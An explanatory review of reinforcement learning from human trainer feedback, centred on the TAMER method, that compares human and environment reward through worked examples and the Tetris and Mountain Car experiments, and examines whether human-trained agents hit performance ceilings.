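# Performance ceilings of agents trained only on human trainer feedback

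## Human reward, environment reward and what counts as a ceiling

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a stream of numbers, called the reward. In most applications, a programmer writes a fixed rule that generates the reward, such as one point for each line the agent clears in Tetris, and the agent searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Reward generated this way is called environment reward.

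A programmer has to write such a rule, and for some tasks nobody knows how. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore also built agents that learn from a person, called the trainer, who watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval, usually by pressing a key. The software turns each signal into a number, called human reward. Some agents learn from human reward alone, while hybrid agents learn from both human reward and environment reward.

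One concern is that an agent with no source of information besides its trainer cannot outperform that trainer. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, whose TAMER method is the starting point for much of this research, partly shared this concern. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they expected an agent's measured performance to be "limited by the information provided by the teacher". This leaves open how much information a teacher provides. Someone who plays a game badly may still recognise good play, but may also miss the value of a move that pays off much later.

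### Basic terms

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard vocabulary with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player steers a figure past obstacles such as skulls. A state is the situation at one moment, here the image on the screen or the last few images. An action is an available move, such as a jump. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "jump when a skull is near". After each action, the game engine gives the agent a reward equal to the points it has just scored, which in Montezuma's Revenge is almost always zero.

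A conventional agent does not look only at the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 10 three steps away contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 to the return at γ = 0.9, the full 10 at γ = 1, and nothing at γ = 0. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a γ below 1 also keeps the return finite in a task that never ends; a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9. Because γ applies once per step, its effect over a given time depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention an earlier system with a high γ of 0.99 but steps of only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept about 13 per cent of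 its value.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Giving up a piece in checkers earns nothing at once, but its Q is high if it leads to a won game. Many algorithms work by estimating Q. The best known, Q-learning, makes this correction after every step:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Each correction carries value back one step, from the state where the reward arrived to the one before it. An agent can therefore learn to value a move in the middle of a game whose only reward comes at the end, but it needs many attempts to do so. The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions contributed to a late reward.

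### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for Tetris. A year later, they extended it to tasks too fast for a trainer to comment on each action.

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. In later experiments, Knox and Stone mapped the keys to +1 and −1 and told trainers that faster pressing meant stronger feedback.

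A key press always arrives late. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in that time a fast task has moved on. TAMER handles this by spreading the credit for each press over the last moments of behaviour, in proportion to the probability that each moment prompted it. The designer picks a probability density f for the trainer's delay. A step that began t seconds before the press and ended t′ seconds before it then receives

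credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t′ to t,

and the credits for one press add up to 1. Take Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car between two steep hills must rock back and forth to reach the top. A step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone gave equal probability to every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press falls exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The step before gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, proposed a gamma distribution instead, a lopsided hump that resembles measured reaction times in visual search. Tetris needs none of this, since the agent placed less than one piece per second and the trainer could judge each placement separately.

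TAMER next uses regression to predict human reward from a list of numerical features that describe a state and an action. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum, Ĥ(s,a) = w · f(s,a), where f(s,a) is now the list of features and w is the list of weights. A neural network could be used instead. After a press of value h, the program combines the features of the recent steps according to their credit, computes the model's prediction for the combination, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap between h and the prediction. It leaves the weights unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The fitted function Ĥ is a reward model, which predicts the feedback the trainer would give to a behaviour.

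Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state. It ignores future approval, so TAMER is myopic (γ = 0). Ĥ only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, not reproduce the trainer's numbers, which is why the model scores pairs of states and actions. Knox and colleagues also tried predicting approval from the state alone and saw no appreciable learning. They reasoned that a trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly against each other, instead of just making the best action stand out in each one.

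The agent has no separate mechanism for trying new things, and Knox and Stone found that it did not need one in their tasks. A trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until the agent predicts less approval for it than for some alternative, and the agent then switches to the alternative. Knox and Stone noted that the agent does need another way of exploring if the trainer does not know about some action or does not know what it is worth.

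### The premise: approval already looks ahead

Knox and Stone justified having an agent ignore future reward, even in tasks with long-term consequences, by assuming that trainers already consider an action's long-term implications when they press the key. For example, a trainer may punish a checkers move that loses no piece, because the trainer can see that it will lose the game. If trainers behave like this, human reward resembles an action value more than an ordinary reward, and the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards because the trainer has already done the credit assignment.

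Other researchers read TAMER the same way. Zhang and colleagues divide learning from approval into methods that treat it as reward and methods that treat it as value, and they place TAMER in the second group. In their interpretation, the trainer has a desired policy in mind, and approval roughly equals the Q of that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent review, classes TAMER among methods that replace the task's reward outright. It credits earlier work with recognizing that human feedback is not a reward in the sense of the standard theory, and describes this insight as the central theoretical contribution of research on such feedback. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that human reward is not an exact replacement for a reward function.

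Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, ran a small test of what happens when the assumption fails. They trained TAMER and Q-learning in a 10-by-10 grid with feedback computed by formula. When the feedback was 1 for every action that matched a target policy and 0 otherwise, both did well. When it was only the immediate reward of the last step, Q-learning still found the best behaviour, but TAMER did badly because it maximised immediate feedback, which did not account for later rewards. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people seldom give feedback based only on immediate reward.

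A more serious challenge is that a trainer may not hold a fixed opinion of each action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green cells. The workers did not know that the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, some an alright dog that took a needless detour, and some a good one. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated the same first step of that round +9.8 on average if they had watched the bad dog, −18.3 if they had watched the alright dog, and −10.8 if they had watched the good one.

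MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that approval behaves like an advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy. On this account, approval measures improvement and fades to zero once the agent always acts correctly. This is a problem for TAMER, because an agent whose model treats fading praise as evidence of a worse action can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues report one such case on a robot. Knox and colleagues partly anticipated the problem in 2009. They conjectured that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so they recommended learners that favour recent feedback.

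The objection weakens the premise less than it may seem to, at least for the question of ceilings. An advantage is still calculated from Q, so it still includes the trainer's view of the long run. The baseline changes, but it is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change the order of those actions at any one moment.

### One now or ten later

Suppose a task begins with a choice between two actions. The quick action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. The slow action gives no immediate reward but leads, with no further decisions, to a reward of 10 five steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the slow action is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9, so it is much better than the quick one.

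Suppose a TAMER agent's trainer can see only two steps ahead. When the agent takes the quick action, the trainer sees it score a point and approves. When it takes the slow action, the trainer sees no reward within two steps and stays silent or disapproves. The model learns a high Ĥ for the quick action and a low Ĥ for the slow one, so the agent takes the quick action, with its reward of 1, every time. More feedback from the same trainer only reinforces these estimates.

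With a trainer who can see all five steps, the same algorithm learns the slow action after one or two key presses, without having to discover the 10 by itself.

An agent trained on environment reward has neither this help nor this limit. If it uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 (so each new estimate replaces the old one), its first walk along the slow path gives the last step a value of 10. Each later walk gives a value to the step before that, first 9, then 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6. On the sixth walk, the opening choice reaches 5.9 and overtakes the 1.

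| Learning signal | Quick action | Slow action | What the agent learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward, trainer sees two steps, γ = 0 | approval | silence or disapproval | quick |
| Human reward, trainer sees five steps, γ = 0 | disapproval | approval | slow |
| Environment reward, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | quick |
| Environment reward, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 5.9 | slow |

Environment reward with γ = 0 fails in the same way as the short-sighted trainer. The last agent succeeds because it has both a score that records the 10 and a discount factor that gives it enough weight. The break-even point, where 10γ⁵ = 1, is γ ≈ 0.63. Shah and colleagues give a similar five-state case in which the better direction flips at γ = 0.6.

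If the agent ever took the slow path, the short-sighted trainer would see the reward of 10 and might reconsider. But the praise would come at the end of the path, and TAMER would credit it to the last fraction of a second rather than to the earlier choice to take that path. The trainer would have to remember that choice and reward it the next time the agent made it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval may never make it again. This is the exception that Knox and Stone made for actions whose value the trainer does not know.

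### Four yardsticks

People judge whether an agent surpassed its trainer, or stopped short of what was possible, by comparing its score with one of four things, and they easily confuse these comparisons.

The trainer's skill is the score the trainer would get by performing the task. Since the trainer never has to perform it, there is no direct reason for that score to limit the agent's. Knox and Stone called it intuitive that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one. Their example was piloting a simulated helicopter, which only an expert can do but many people can watch and criticise. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach who could never match the athlete. Both arguments are sensible, but they rest on common sense rather than measurement.

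A TAMER agent depends on the trainer's ability to judge actions, which includes foresight, the ability to predict an action's later consequences. How far the agent can exceed the trainer's own skill depends on what makes the task hard. If the hard part is execution, such as steady hands or fast reactions, a clumsy trainer can still judge well, and the agent can perform far better than the trainer. If the hard part is foresight, judging a move takes much the same thinking as choosing one, so the agent and trainer perform nearly equally. In the example above, anyone can carry out either action, so a trainer who wrongly approves of the quick action would also choose it, and both agent and trainer finish with 1. If the slow path instead required split-second timing that the trainer understood but lacked, a five-step trainer might earn nothing on it and still produce an agent that earns 10.

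The score of the best agent trained on environment reward is only the best result so far, and it depends on the algorithm, the features, the choice of γ and how long the experimenters persisted. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, such an agent may go a long time without any reward signal. If an agent trained on human feedback scores lower, either the trainer did not convey something contained in the game's score, or the two learners differed in some other way. If it scores higher, the agent trained on environment reward may just have been badly tuned.

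The best possible performance is the most that any policy could achieve. It is 10 in the example, but for most interesting tasks nobody knows it.

All four are measured in the task's own score, which a TAMER agent never receives. Knox and Stone separate the learning objective, which the agent optimises, from the task objective, on which experimenters evaluate it. An agent can do perfectly on the learning objective and badly on the task objective. For example, the agent with the two-step trainer collects all the available approval but only a tenth of the points.

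### Plateaus, ceilings and totals

A plateau is a flat stretch in the learning curve. It is a ceiling only if the training signal itself sets a limit that more training of the same kind would not lift. The two-step trainer imposes a ceiling, but many plateaus have other explanations. The features may be too crude to express a better policy, the corrections to the model may be too coarse, or the session may have been too short. Trainers also stop giving feedback. In the first Tetris experiments, most had stopped by the end of the fifth game, so the flat part of the curve mostly shows agents that had nothing new to learn from. To establish a ceiling, an experimenter would have to continue the same kind of signal, improve the learner, and still see no gain. Few studies in this field do all of that.

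Results also depend on whether one measures final performance, the level an agent reaches at the end of learning, or cumulative performance, the total it earns along the way. Suppose the agent trained on environment reward explores by acting at random one time in ten. It then starts down the slow path in about one attempt out of twenty, so the six walks it needs take roughly 120 attempts, during which it earns about 174 points. An agent with a five-step trainer earns close to 1,200 over the same number of attempts, nearly seven times as much. Once exploration is switched off, both earn 10 per attempt, so their final performance is equal. An agent with the two-step trainer earns about 120 points in total and still earns only 1 per attempt at the end. Knox and Stone drew the same distinction from their own experiments in 2009, in which TAMER agents did better in the short term, but well-tuned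 agents trained on environment reward reached a higher peak after many more trials.

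## Tetris: fast learning that stopped at about 66 lines

Knox and Stone first tried TAMER on Tetris. Their agents learned faster than any earlier program they could find, but levelled off at about 66 lines, while the best of those programs cleared thousands of times as many.

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high. The player turns each piece and shifts it sideways as it falls. A full row disappears and counts as one cleared line, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Like most Tetris programs, the TAMER agent chooses each piece's final position instead of steering it. It picks from a list of legal positions without knowing what the next piece will be. Each piece adds four squares and each cleared line removes ten, so clearing a line takes about 2.5 pieces, and a game of 66 lines lasts roughly 165 pieces.

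### Nine trainers, ten games

Knox and Stone recruited five trainers who knew artificial intelligence well and four with no background in computer science. Each trainer did three runs of ten games. The first two were practice, and the published results come from the third. While one piece fell, the trainer could judge where the agent had put the previous one. Knox and Stone advised trainers to punish anything connected with a bad habit and to reward a long-awaited move heavily when it finally appeared. The trainer whose agent cleared the most lines over the ten games won a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

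The agent described the board with a set of features that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had introduced in the 1990s: the height of each column, the difference in height between each pair of neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column, and the number of holes (empty squares with a filled square somewhere above them). Papers usually count 22 features in this set, including a constant. TAMER's model was a weighted sum of the changes that a placement makes to them:

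Ĥ(s,a) = w · [f(board after a) − f(board before a)]

The second term is the same for every placement of a given piece, so the agent in effect picks the placement whose resulting board has the highest w · f.

By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents trained on environment reward:

| Method | Learns from | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to peak | Board features |
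|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | human reward | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 | Bertsekas set |
| RRL-KBR | environment reward | 5 | 50 | 120 | relational description |
| Policy iteration | environment reward | no learning before game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 | Bertsekas set |
| Genetic algorithm | environment reward | no learning before game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 | its own set |
| Cross-entropy search | environment reward | no learning before game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 | Bertsekas set |

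RRL-KBR and policy iteration both estimate how many more lines the player will clear from a given position. The genetic algorithm and cross-entropy search do not estimate this. Cross-entropy search draws many random sets of weights, plays games with each, keeps the best-scoring sets and draws the next batch around them.

TAMER has a large early lead, even over policy iteration, which began from hand-written weights that already cleared about 30 lines. In the long run, the order reverses. The fully trained cross-entropy agent clears more lines in one game than a TAMER agent averaging 66 lines a game would clear in 5,000 games.

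The figure of 65.89 is imprecise because Tetris scores vary widely from game to game, even for a fixed policy. In *Bitboard version of Tetris AI*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran two strong controllers for 10,000 games each on a smaller board and found standard deviations almost equal to the averages. If TAMER's scores varied as much, an average over nine games would have a standard error of about 22 lines.

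The average also doesn't show how trainers differed. The best single game reached 809 lines, which alone raised that game's average by 90. Knox and Stone attribute the variation in scores to the randomness of Tetris, but if every piece carries the same small risk of ending the game, an agent that averages 66 lines will reach 809 only about once in 200,000 games. The agent that scored 809 almost certainly had a much higher average than 66, so at least one trainer got well past the group's plateau with the same model and the same two keys.

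### Same features, different learners

The gap between TAMER's 66 lines and the cross-entropy agent's 348,895 reflects differences in both training signal and learning method. The table gives some idea of how much the learning method matters. Policy iteration and cross-entropy search used the same features and environment reward, but their peaks differ by a factor of 110. Knox and Stone also trained an agent on environment reward with Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that, like TAMER, adjusts its weights a little after each step. It reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Among these incremental learners, TAMER had the fastest start and the highest final score.

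Sources disagree about which features the cross-entropy agent used. Algorta and Şimşek, in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019), list it under a stronger feature set, which would make the comparison with TAMER unfair. Knox and Stone list it under the Bertsekas set, as do Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013). The genetic algorithm is less comparable to TAMER. It came from a group whose 2005 version used its own features and could also see the next piece, according to Algorta and Şimşek.

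The cross-entropy agent uses the same features as TAMER and also picks the placement with the highest weighted sum. TAMER's linear model could therefore represent the weights that clear some 350,000 lines a game, a policy thousands of times better than the one the trainers produced. This is fairly strong evidence that something other than the form of the model limited the agents.

### Why the curve went flat

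Knox and Stone found that the amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then plummeted, although the games lasted about as long as before. Most trainers had stopped training by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Most agents therefore played with frozen weights from the sixth game on.

The instructions may have encouraged trainers a little to stop early. The five trainers with a background in artificial intelligence read that if they got bored because the agent was "too good and never loses", they could speed it up and stop giving feedback. Knox and Stone evidently came to see early stopping as a problem, because in the instructions for their next task they called trainers settling for "good enough" one of the biggest dangers to the results.

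Still, the trainers themselves explained that further feedback did no good, and Knox and Stone's informal analysis also attributed the ceiling to the learning algorithm. They suspected that its fixed step size was the problem. An agent that always moves its weights by the same fraction of the latest error never averages out the noise in its feedback, whereas the successful methods collect results from many games before each change. The agents that Knox and Stone had tried to train with Q-learning and Sarsa share this weakness.

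They also suspected that a weighted sum can represent a good policy but not a good model of human reward. Good play only requires ranking placements correctly, but the regression also pushes the weights to match the number of key presses across very different boards. Suppose that on a badly damaged board every placement creates at least one hole, and the trainer approves the least harmful one with a press worth +1. The model, which gives holes a negative weight, had predicted −0.5. With a step size of 0.01, the correction raises the weight on holes by 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. The agent then penalizes holes slightly less on every board and plays worse, even though the trainer judged the placement correctly.

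Gabillon and colleagues make a similar conjecture about learning from environment reward. They argue that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their expected scores, which would explain why methods that search directly for a policy had done much better than methods that estimate those scores.

In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), Knox and Stone say that they had improved the algorithm since the experiments and that its final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high", or roughly 330 to 660 lines, but they give no data. The feedback still came from a person pressing two keys, so if the anecdote is even roughly right, human reward was not what limited the earlier agent to 66 lines.

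### Keeping the trainers at the keys

If the problem was that trainers stopped, persuading them to continue should help. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 51 people who trained Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. One group used the ordinary TAMER screen. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game so far. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, calculated from the distance between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. Any key press lowered the uncertainty bar, even if the trainer's judgment was poor.

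To measure progress, Li and colleagues saved each agent's policy after every 200 placements and had it play 20 games without a trainer.

| What the trainer saw | Trainers | Feedback, compared with the ordinary screen | Placements during training, compared with the ordinary screen | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Agent's performance | 16 | 165% more | 565% more | 1,241.8 |
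| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 274% more | 645.1 |

Trainers gave significantly more feedback with either chart, but neither difference in final score was statistically significant. The group that gave by far the most feedback had the lowest average score. The longer journal version, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), shows more clearly that practically all the improvement came in the first 400 to 600 placements. Performance then stagnated in every group, although many trainers continued.

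Li and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty chart had distracted trainers into pressing keys just to shrink the bar. To test this, they took the ordinary group's feedback and added random approval or disapproval to some of the placements those trainers had let pass. With a quarter of those placements changed, the retrained agents ended with about the same score as the uncertainty group's agents. Careless feedback could therefore account for the drop, though the simulation can't show that the trainers actually behaved this way. The uncertainty group's feedback also covered a wider range of boards, including stacks piled high in the middle, and within that group, trainers whose feedback covered a narrower range trained better agents.

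Trainers generally seem to give frequent feedback at first and much less soon after. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe this pattern in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* as a finding of earlier TAMER research. But given the 2013 experiment, the drop in feedback is unlikely to have caused the first plateau. A trainer who quit after five games of 66 lines had watched about 800 placements, more than the later agents needed to stop improving. The 2008 trainers were probably right that they could not improve that agent further.

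The ordinary group saw only the old kind of screen, yet its agents cleared 926.5 lines, 14 times as many as the first trainers' agents. They had 46 features instead of 22, with the additions being two measures of wells (deep narrow gaps in the stack) and the square of every feature. The features may not explain the whole gain, because other details also differed, including how long people could train and how the agents were tested. Even so, changing the learner and the set-up raised the plateau far more than extra feedback did.

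### Later records on environment reward

Agents trained on environment reward kept improving, largely through better features. Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player according to Algorta and Şimşek, picked six features by hand, such as the height at which a piece lands and the number of changes between filled and empty squares along each row. In 2009, Thiery and Scherrer added three more and set the weights with cross-entropy search, raising the average to about 35 million lines. Gabillon and colleagues then reached 51 million with the same nine features and a form of policy iteration that searches for a policy directly.

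On a board only 10 squares high, cross-entropy search cleared about 500 lines with the Bertsekas feature set and 3,000 with the nine newer features. An older policy iteration method that estimates values improved only from 350 to 400. Better features helped much more when the learner could exploit them, which is a reason for caution in guessing how much they would have helped TAMER.

When Chen and colleagues retested the 2013 weights on the full board, they measured an average of about 75 million lines. They could run only ten games, and the standard deviation was 65 million, so the result is compatible with the old figure and is not a new record. Because these games take so long, research has moved towards the smaller board, where the highest average in their comparison is 4,900 lines. Their own agent reaches about 3,830 lines after 61,440 placements, which is very few for this literature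 but still about a hundred times as many as the 2013 TAMER agents needed to reach their plateau, though those agents played on the larger and easier board.

### What the trainers could see

The features and the learning rule explain much of the gap between 66 and 900 lines, but they don't obviously explain the gap between 900 and 350,000, since the 46 features include all those the cross-entropy agent used. Either the regression on human reward kept failing to find good weights, or the trainers could not tell good placements from slightly better ones.

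The second possibility is easy to underestimate. An agent that averages 926 lines loses once in about 2,300 placements, and one that averages 350,000 loses once in about 870,000. A trainer who watches 600 placements will probably see neither of them lose. To prefer the better agent, the trainer must notice small flaws in the shape of the stack and know how they will affect the game thousands of pieces later. Cross-entropy search on environment reward doesn't need this foresight, because it plays each game to the end and counts the lines cleared. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) concedes that a myopic learner shifts work onto the trainer, who has to micromanage its behaviour. The paper also describes 50 lines a game as visually impressive play, and a trainer who is already impressed has little reason to look for faults.

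Dellacherie's controller suggests that ordinary knowledge of Tetris can produce strong play if a person can express it. With hand-set weights, it cleared 660,000 lines on a strict version of the game, and it was the best Tetris program until 2008. But Dellacherie chose the features and tuned the weights by trial and error, while a TAMER trainer can only approve or disapprove of placements one at a time. Nobody has reported the obvious check of comparing trainers' key presses with a strong controller's rankings on the same boards.

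It is also unknown whether any of these agents played better than their trainers, because Knox and Stone did not report how well the nine trainers could play. Even scores from ordinary games would be hard to interpret, because a person has to steer each piece before it lands and the agent doesn't, so an agent could win just by avoiding steering mistakes. Algorta and Şimşek maintain that experts who play without time pressure are still far better than any program, but they give no scores. At one piece a second, a game of 51 million lines would take about four years, but at the level of 66 lines a fair test would have been easy. Each trainer could have chosen placements from the agent's own list, without a clock, for a few dozen games.

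## Mountain Car and Cart Pole: human reward, environment reward and both together

The Tetris agents differed in both learning method and training signal, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from human reward. Mountain Car allows a closer comparison because agents trained on human reward and agents trained on environment reward can use the same kind of model and adjust it slightly after every step. The environment reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the hilltop, so an episode's score is minus the number of steps, and scores closer to zero are better.

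### Nineteen trainers against two tuned agents

In 2009, Knox and Stone had 19 people train Mountain Car agents with TAMER. Each person did three runs of 20 episodes. The first run was practice, and the published results combine the other two. The rival agents used Sarsa(λ), which makes almost the same correction as Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the best one available. The λ in the name controls how far back each correction reaches along the recent path. Both kinds of agent described the car's position and velocity with a grid of overlapping bell-shaped features and made predictions from a weighted sum of them.

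Sarsa's results depend on settings such as α, λ and the share of moves it makes at random. Knox and Stone searched for good values by varying one setting at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating this at least 50 times. They ran the search twice, tuning one agent for total reward after 3 episodes and another for total reward after 20.

On average, the TAMER agents outperformed the 3-episode agent throughout. They also outperformed the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Over all 20 episodes, they earned more total reward than either agent.

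Performance depended a good deal on the trainer. The best five trainers' agents outperformed both Sarsa agents throughout the run, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

A five-episode lead is small compared with the hundreds of games in Tetris, but the learning curves leave out the experience used to tune Sarsa. Each round of tuning ran the agent again on environment reward. The curves also leave out the trainers' practice run, which was only 20 episodes long.

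The experiment was too short to show where any of the agents would have stopped improving. It also can't show whether an agent outperformed its trainer, because Knox and Stone did not report how quickly the trainers could drive the car themselves.

### Rich but flawed, poor but flawless

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explained their results by the differences between the two signals. They described environment reward as flawless, because it defines the task, but poor in information. In Mountain Car, a good push and a bad push both receive −1, so a single reward doesn't show which was better. Human reward is rich in information, since each key press separates good behaviour from bad and reflects the trainer's view of the long run, but it is flawed because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low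 standards.

On this account, TAMER agents should learn quickly and then stop improving too soon. In 2010, Knox and Stone wrote that this had happened "in some cases". In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they described it as typical for TAMER agents to learn faster than agents trained on environment reward, but "to a lower performance plateau".

The first half of that claim has better evidence than the second. In Tetris the plateau was far lower, but the learning methods differed. In the 2009 Mountain Car study, TAMER agents did not fall behind on average within 20 episodes, although those with the worst trainers did. In the longer, later experiments, the TAMER agent was a finished model that no longer received feedback, so its curve was flat by design. Those experiments can show that a typical trainer's finished model leaves room for improvement, but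 not that further training by the same person would have failed to improve it.

### Eight ways to combine the signals

If the two signals have opposite strengths, an agent that uses both might learn quickly and still reach a high level. Knox and Stone called such hybrid agents TAMER+RL. In the 2010 version, a person finishes training a TAMER agent before Sarsa(λ) starts learning from environment reward with help from the finished reward model Ĥ. Performance is measured only by environment reward.

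Knox and Stone tried eight ways of giving this help, and four worked well. In the formulas below, β sets the weight of the trainer's model.

| Method | Formula | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a) | the reward that Sarsa learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a) | the action values, both for choosing actions and for learning |
| Action biasing | choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a) | only the choice of action |
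| Control sharing | with probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise let Sarsa choose | only the choice of action |

In every method except Q augmentation, β shrinks by a fixed factor after each episode, so the agent can rely on the trainer early without keeping the trainer's mistakes forever.

The other four methods helped little or did harm:

- Adding Ĥ to Sarsa's list of features consistently made learning worse. Knox and Stone suspected that this was because one correction to the weight on such a feature changes the value of every action in every state.
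- Adding "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action helped with the best trainer's model but hurt badly with a typical one.
- Training Q to imitate Ĥ on 100,000 random examples before learning began gave a small and unreliable gain.
- Rewarding the agent for reaching states with higher predicted approval had the least effect of all.

The last result fits the earlier finding that TAMER learned almost nothing from a model of approval based on states alone. Knox and Stone inferred that human reward mostly ranks the actions within a state and gives little information about which states are better. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

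### How action biasing gives way to experience

Suppose Sarsa estimates that pushing right from the valley floor is worth −60 and pushing left −62. The trainer's model predicts −0.5 for pushing right and +0.8 for pushing left. With β = 10, action biasing compares

right: −60 + 10 × (−0.5) = −65

left: −62 + 10 × 0.8 = −54

so the agent pushes left, as the trainer would want.

After each episode, β falls to 0.98 of its previous value. The trainer's preference gives left an advantage of 1.3β, while Sarsa's values give right an advantage of 2, so the agent pushes left as long as β is above about 1.54. That lasts for 92 episodes. By episode 200, β is down to 0.18, the sums are −60.1 for right and −61.9 for left, and the agent pushes right.

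This calculation keeps Sarsa's estimates fixed to isolate the effect of β. In a real run, the agent would push left during those 92 episodes and update its estimate from the results. If pushing left is really worth −55, the estimate rises towards −55 and the agent keeps pushing left after the trainer's influence has gone. If the trainer was wrong, the estimate stays near −62 and the agent switches. The agent therefore tries the action the trainer prefers first, but keeps choosing it only if the environment reward is high enough.

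Q augmentation gets a similar result without shrinking β. In this method, Sarsa corrects the sum of Q and βĤ, so Q can gradually cancel the trainer's mistakes.

Reward shaping is riskier because approval accumulates in the return. With β = 10 and a predicted approval of +0.5, the agent receives −1 + 5 = +4 per step. It then gets more reward by driving around in approved ways than by reaching the hilltop, at least until β shrinks.

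### Five hundred episodes with a typical and an excellent trainer

For the 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone took two reward models from the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents, one ranked near the middle by total environment reward and the other ranked best. Each hybrid learned for 500 episodes, and the results are averages over at least 30 runs. For each method that needed an input parameter, Knox and Stone tried four to six powers of ten and reported the value with the best total reward.

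The experiments also used two starting points for Sarsa's action values. An optimistic agent starts at 0, which is better than any real outcome because every step lowers the total reward. A pessimistic agent starts at about −120, because a good policy needs roughly 120 steps from a bad starting position. Sarsa alone did better over 500 episodes with the optimistic start, because each action it tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to untried ones. The same start hinders a hybrid. The trainer steers the agent towards good actions, their values drop from 0 to something realistic, and the untried bad actions, still valued at 0, begin to look better. Nearly every hybrid therefore did better with the pessimistic start.

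With that start, reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing all beat Sarsa alone, both in total reward and over the last 100 episodes. They also had better final performance than the TAMER agent that used the same trainer's model. Action biasing had the highest total reward with both trainers and roughly tied for the best final performance.

Only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward over 500 episodes than a TAMER agent that followed the best trainer's model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation earned less than the TAMER agent but more than Sarsa, so the TAMER agent must also have earned more than Sarsa, even though it learned nothing during those episodes. The "lower plateau" therefore describes typical trainers more than human reward in general.

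Knox and Stone then checked whether Sarsa just needed more training. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes, it averaged −102.8 per episode after episode 900 with the optimistic start and −98.8 with the pessimistic one. Almost all the pessimistic hybrids that had beaten Sarsa after 500 episodes were still better than these averages. They concluded that the hybrids reached levels Sarsa could not reach in twice the training time, "and possibly ever".

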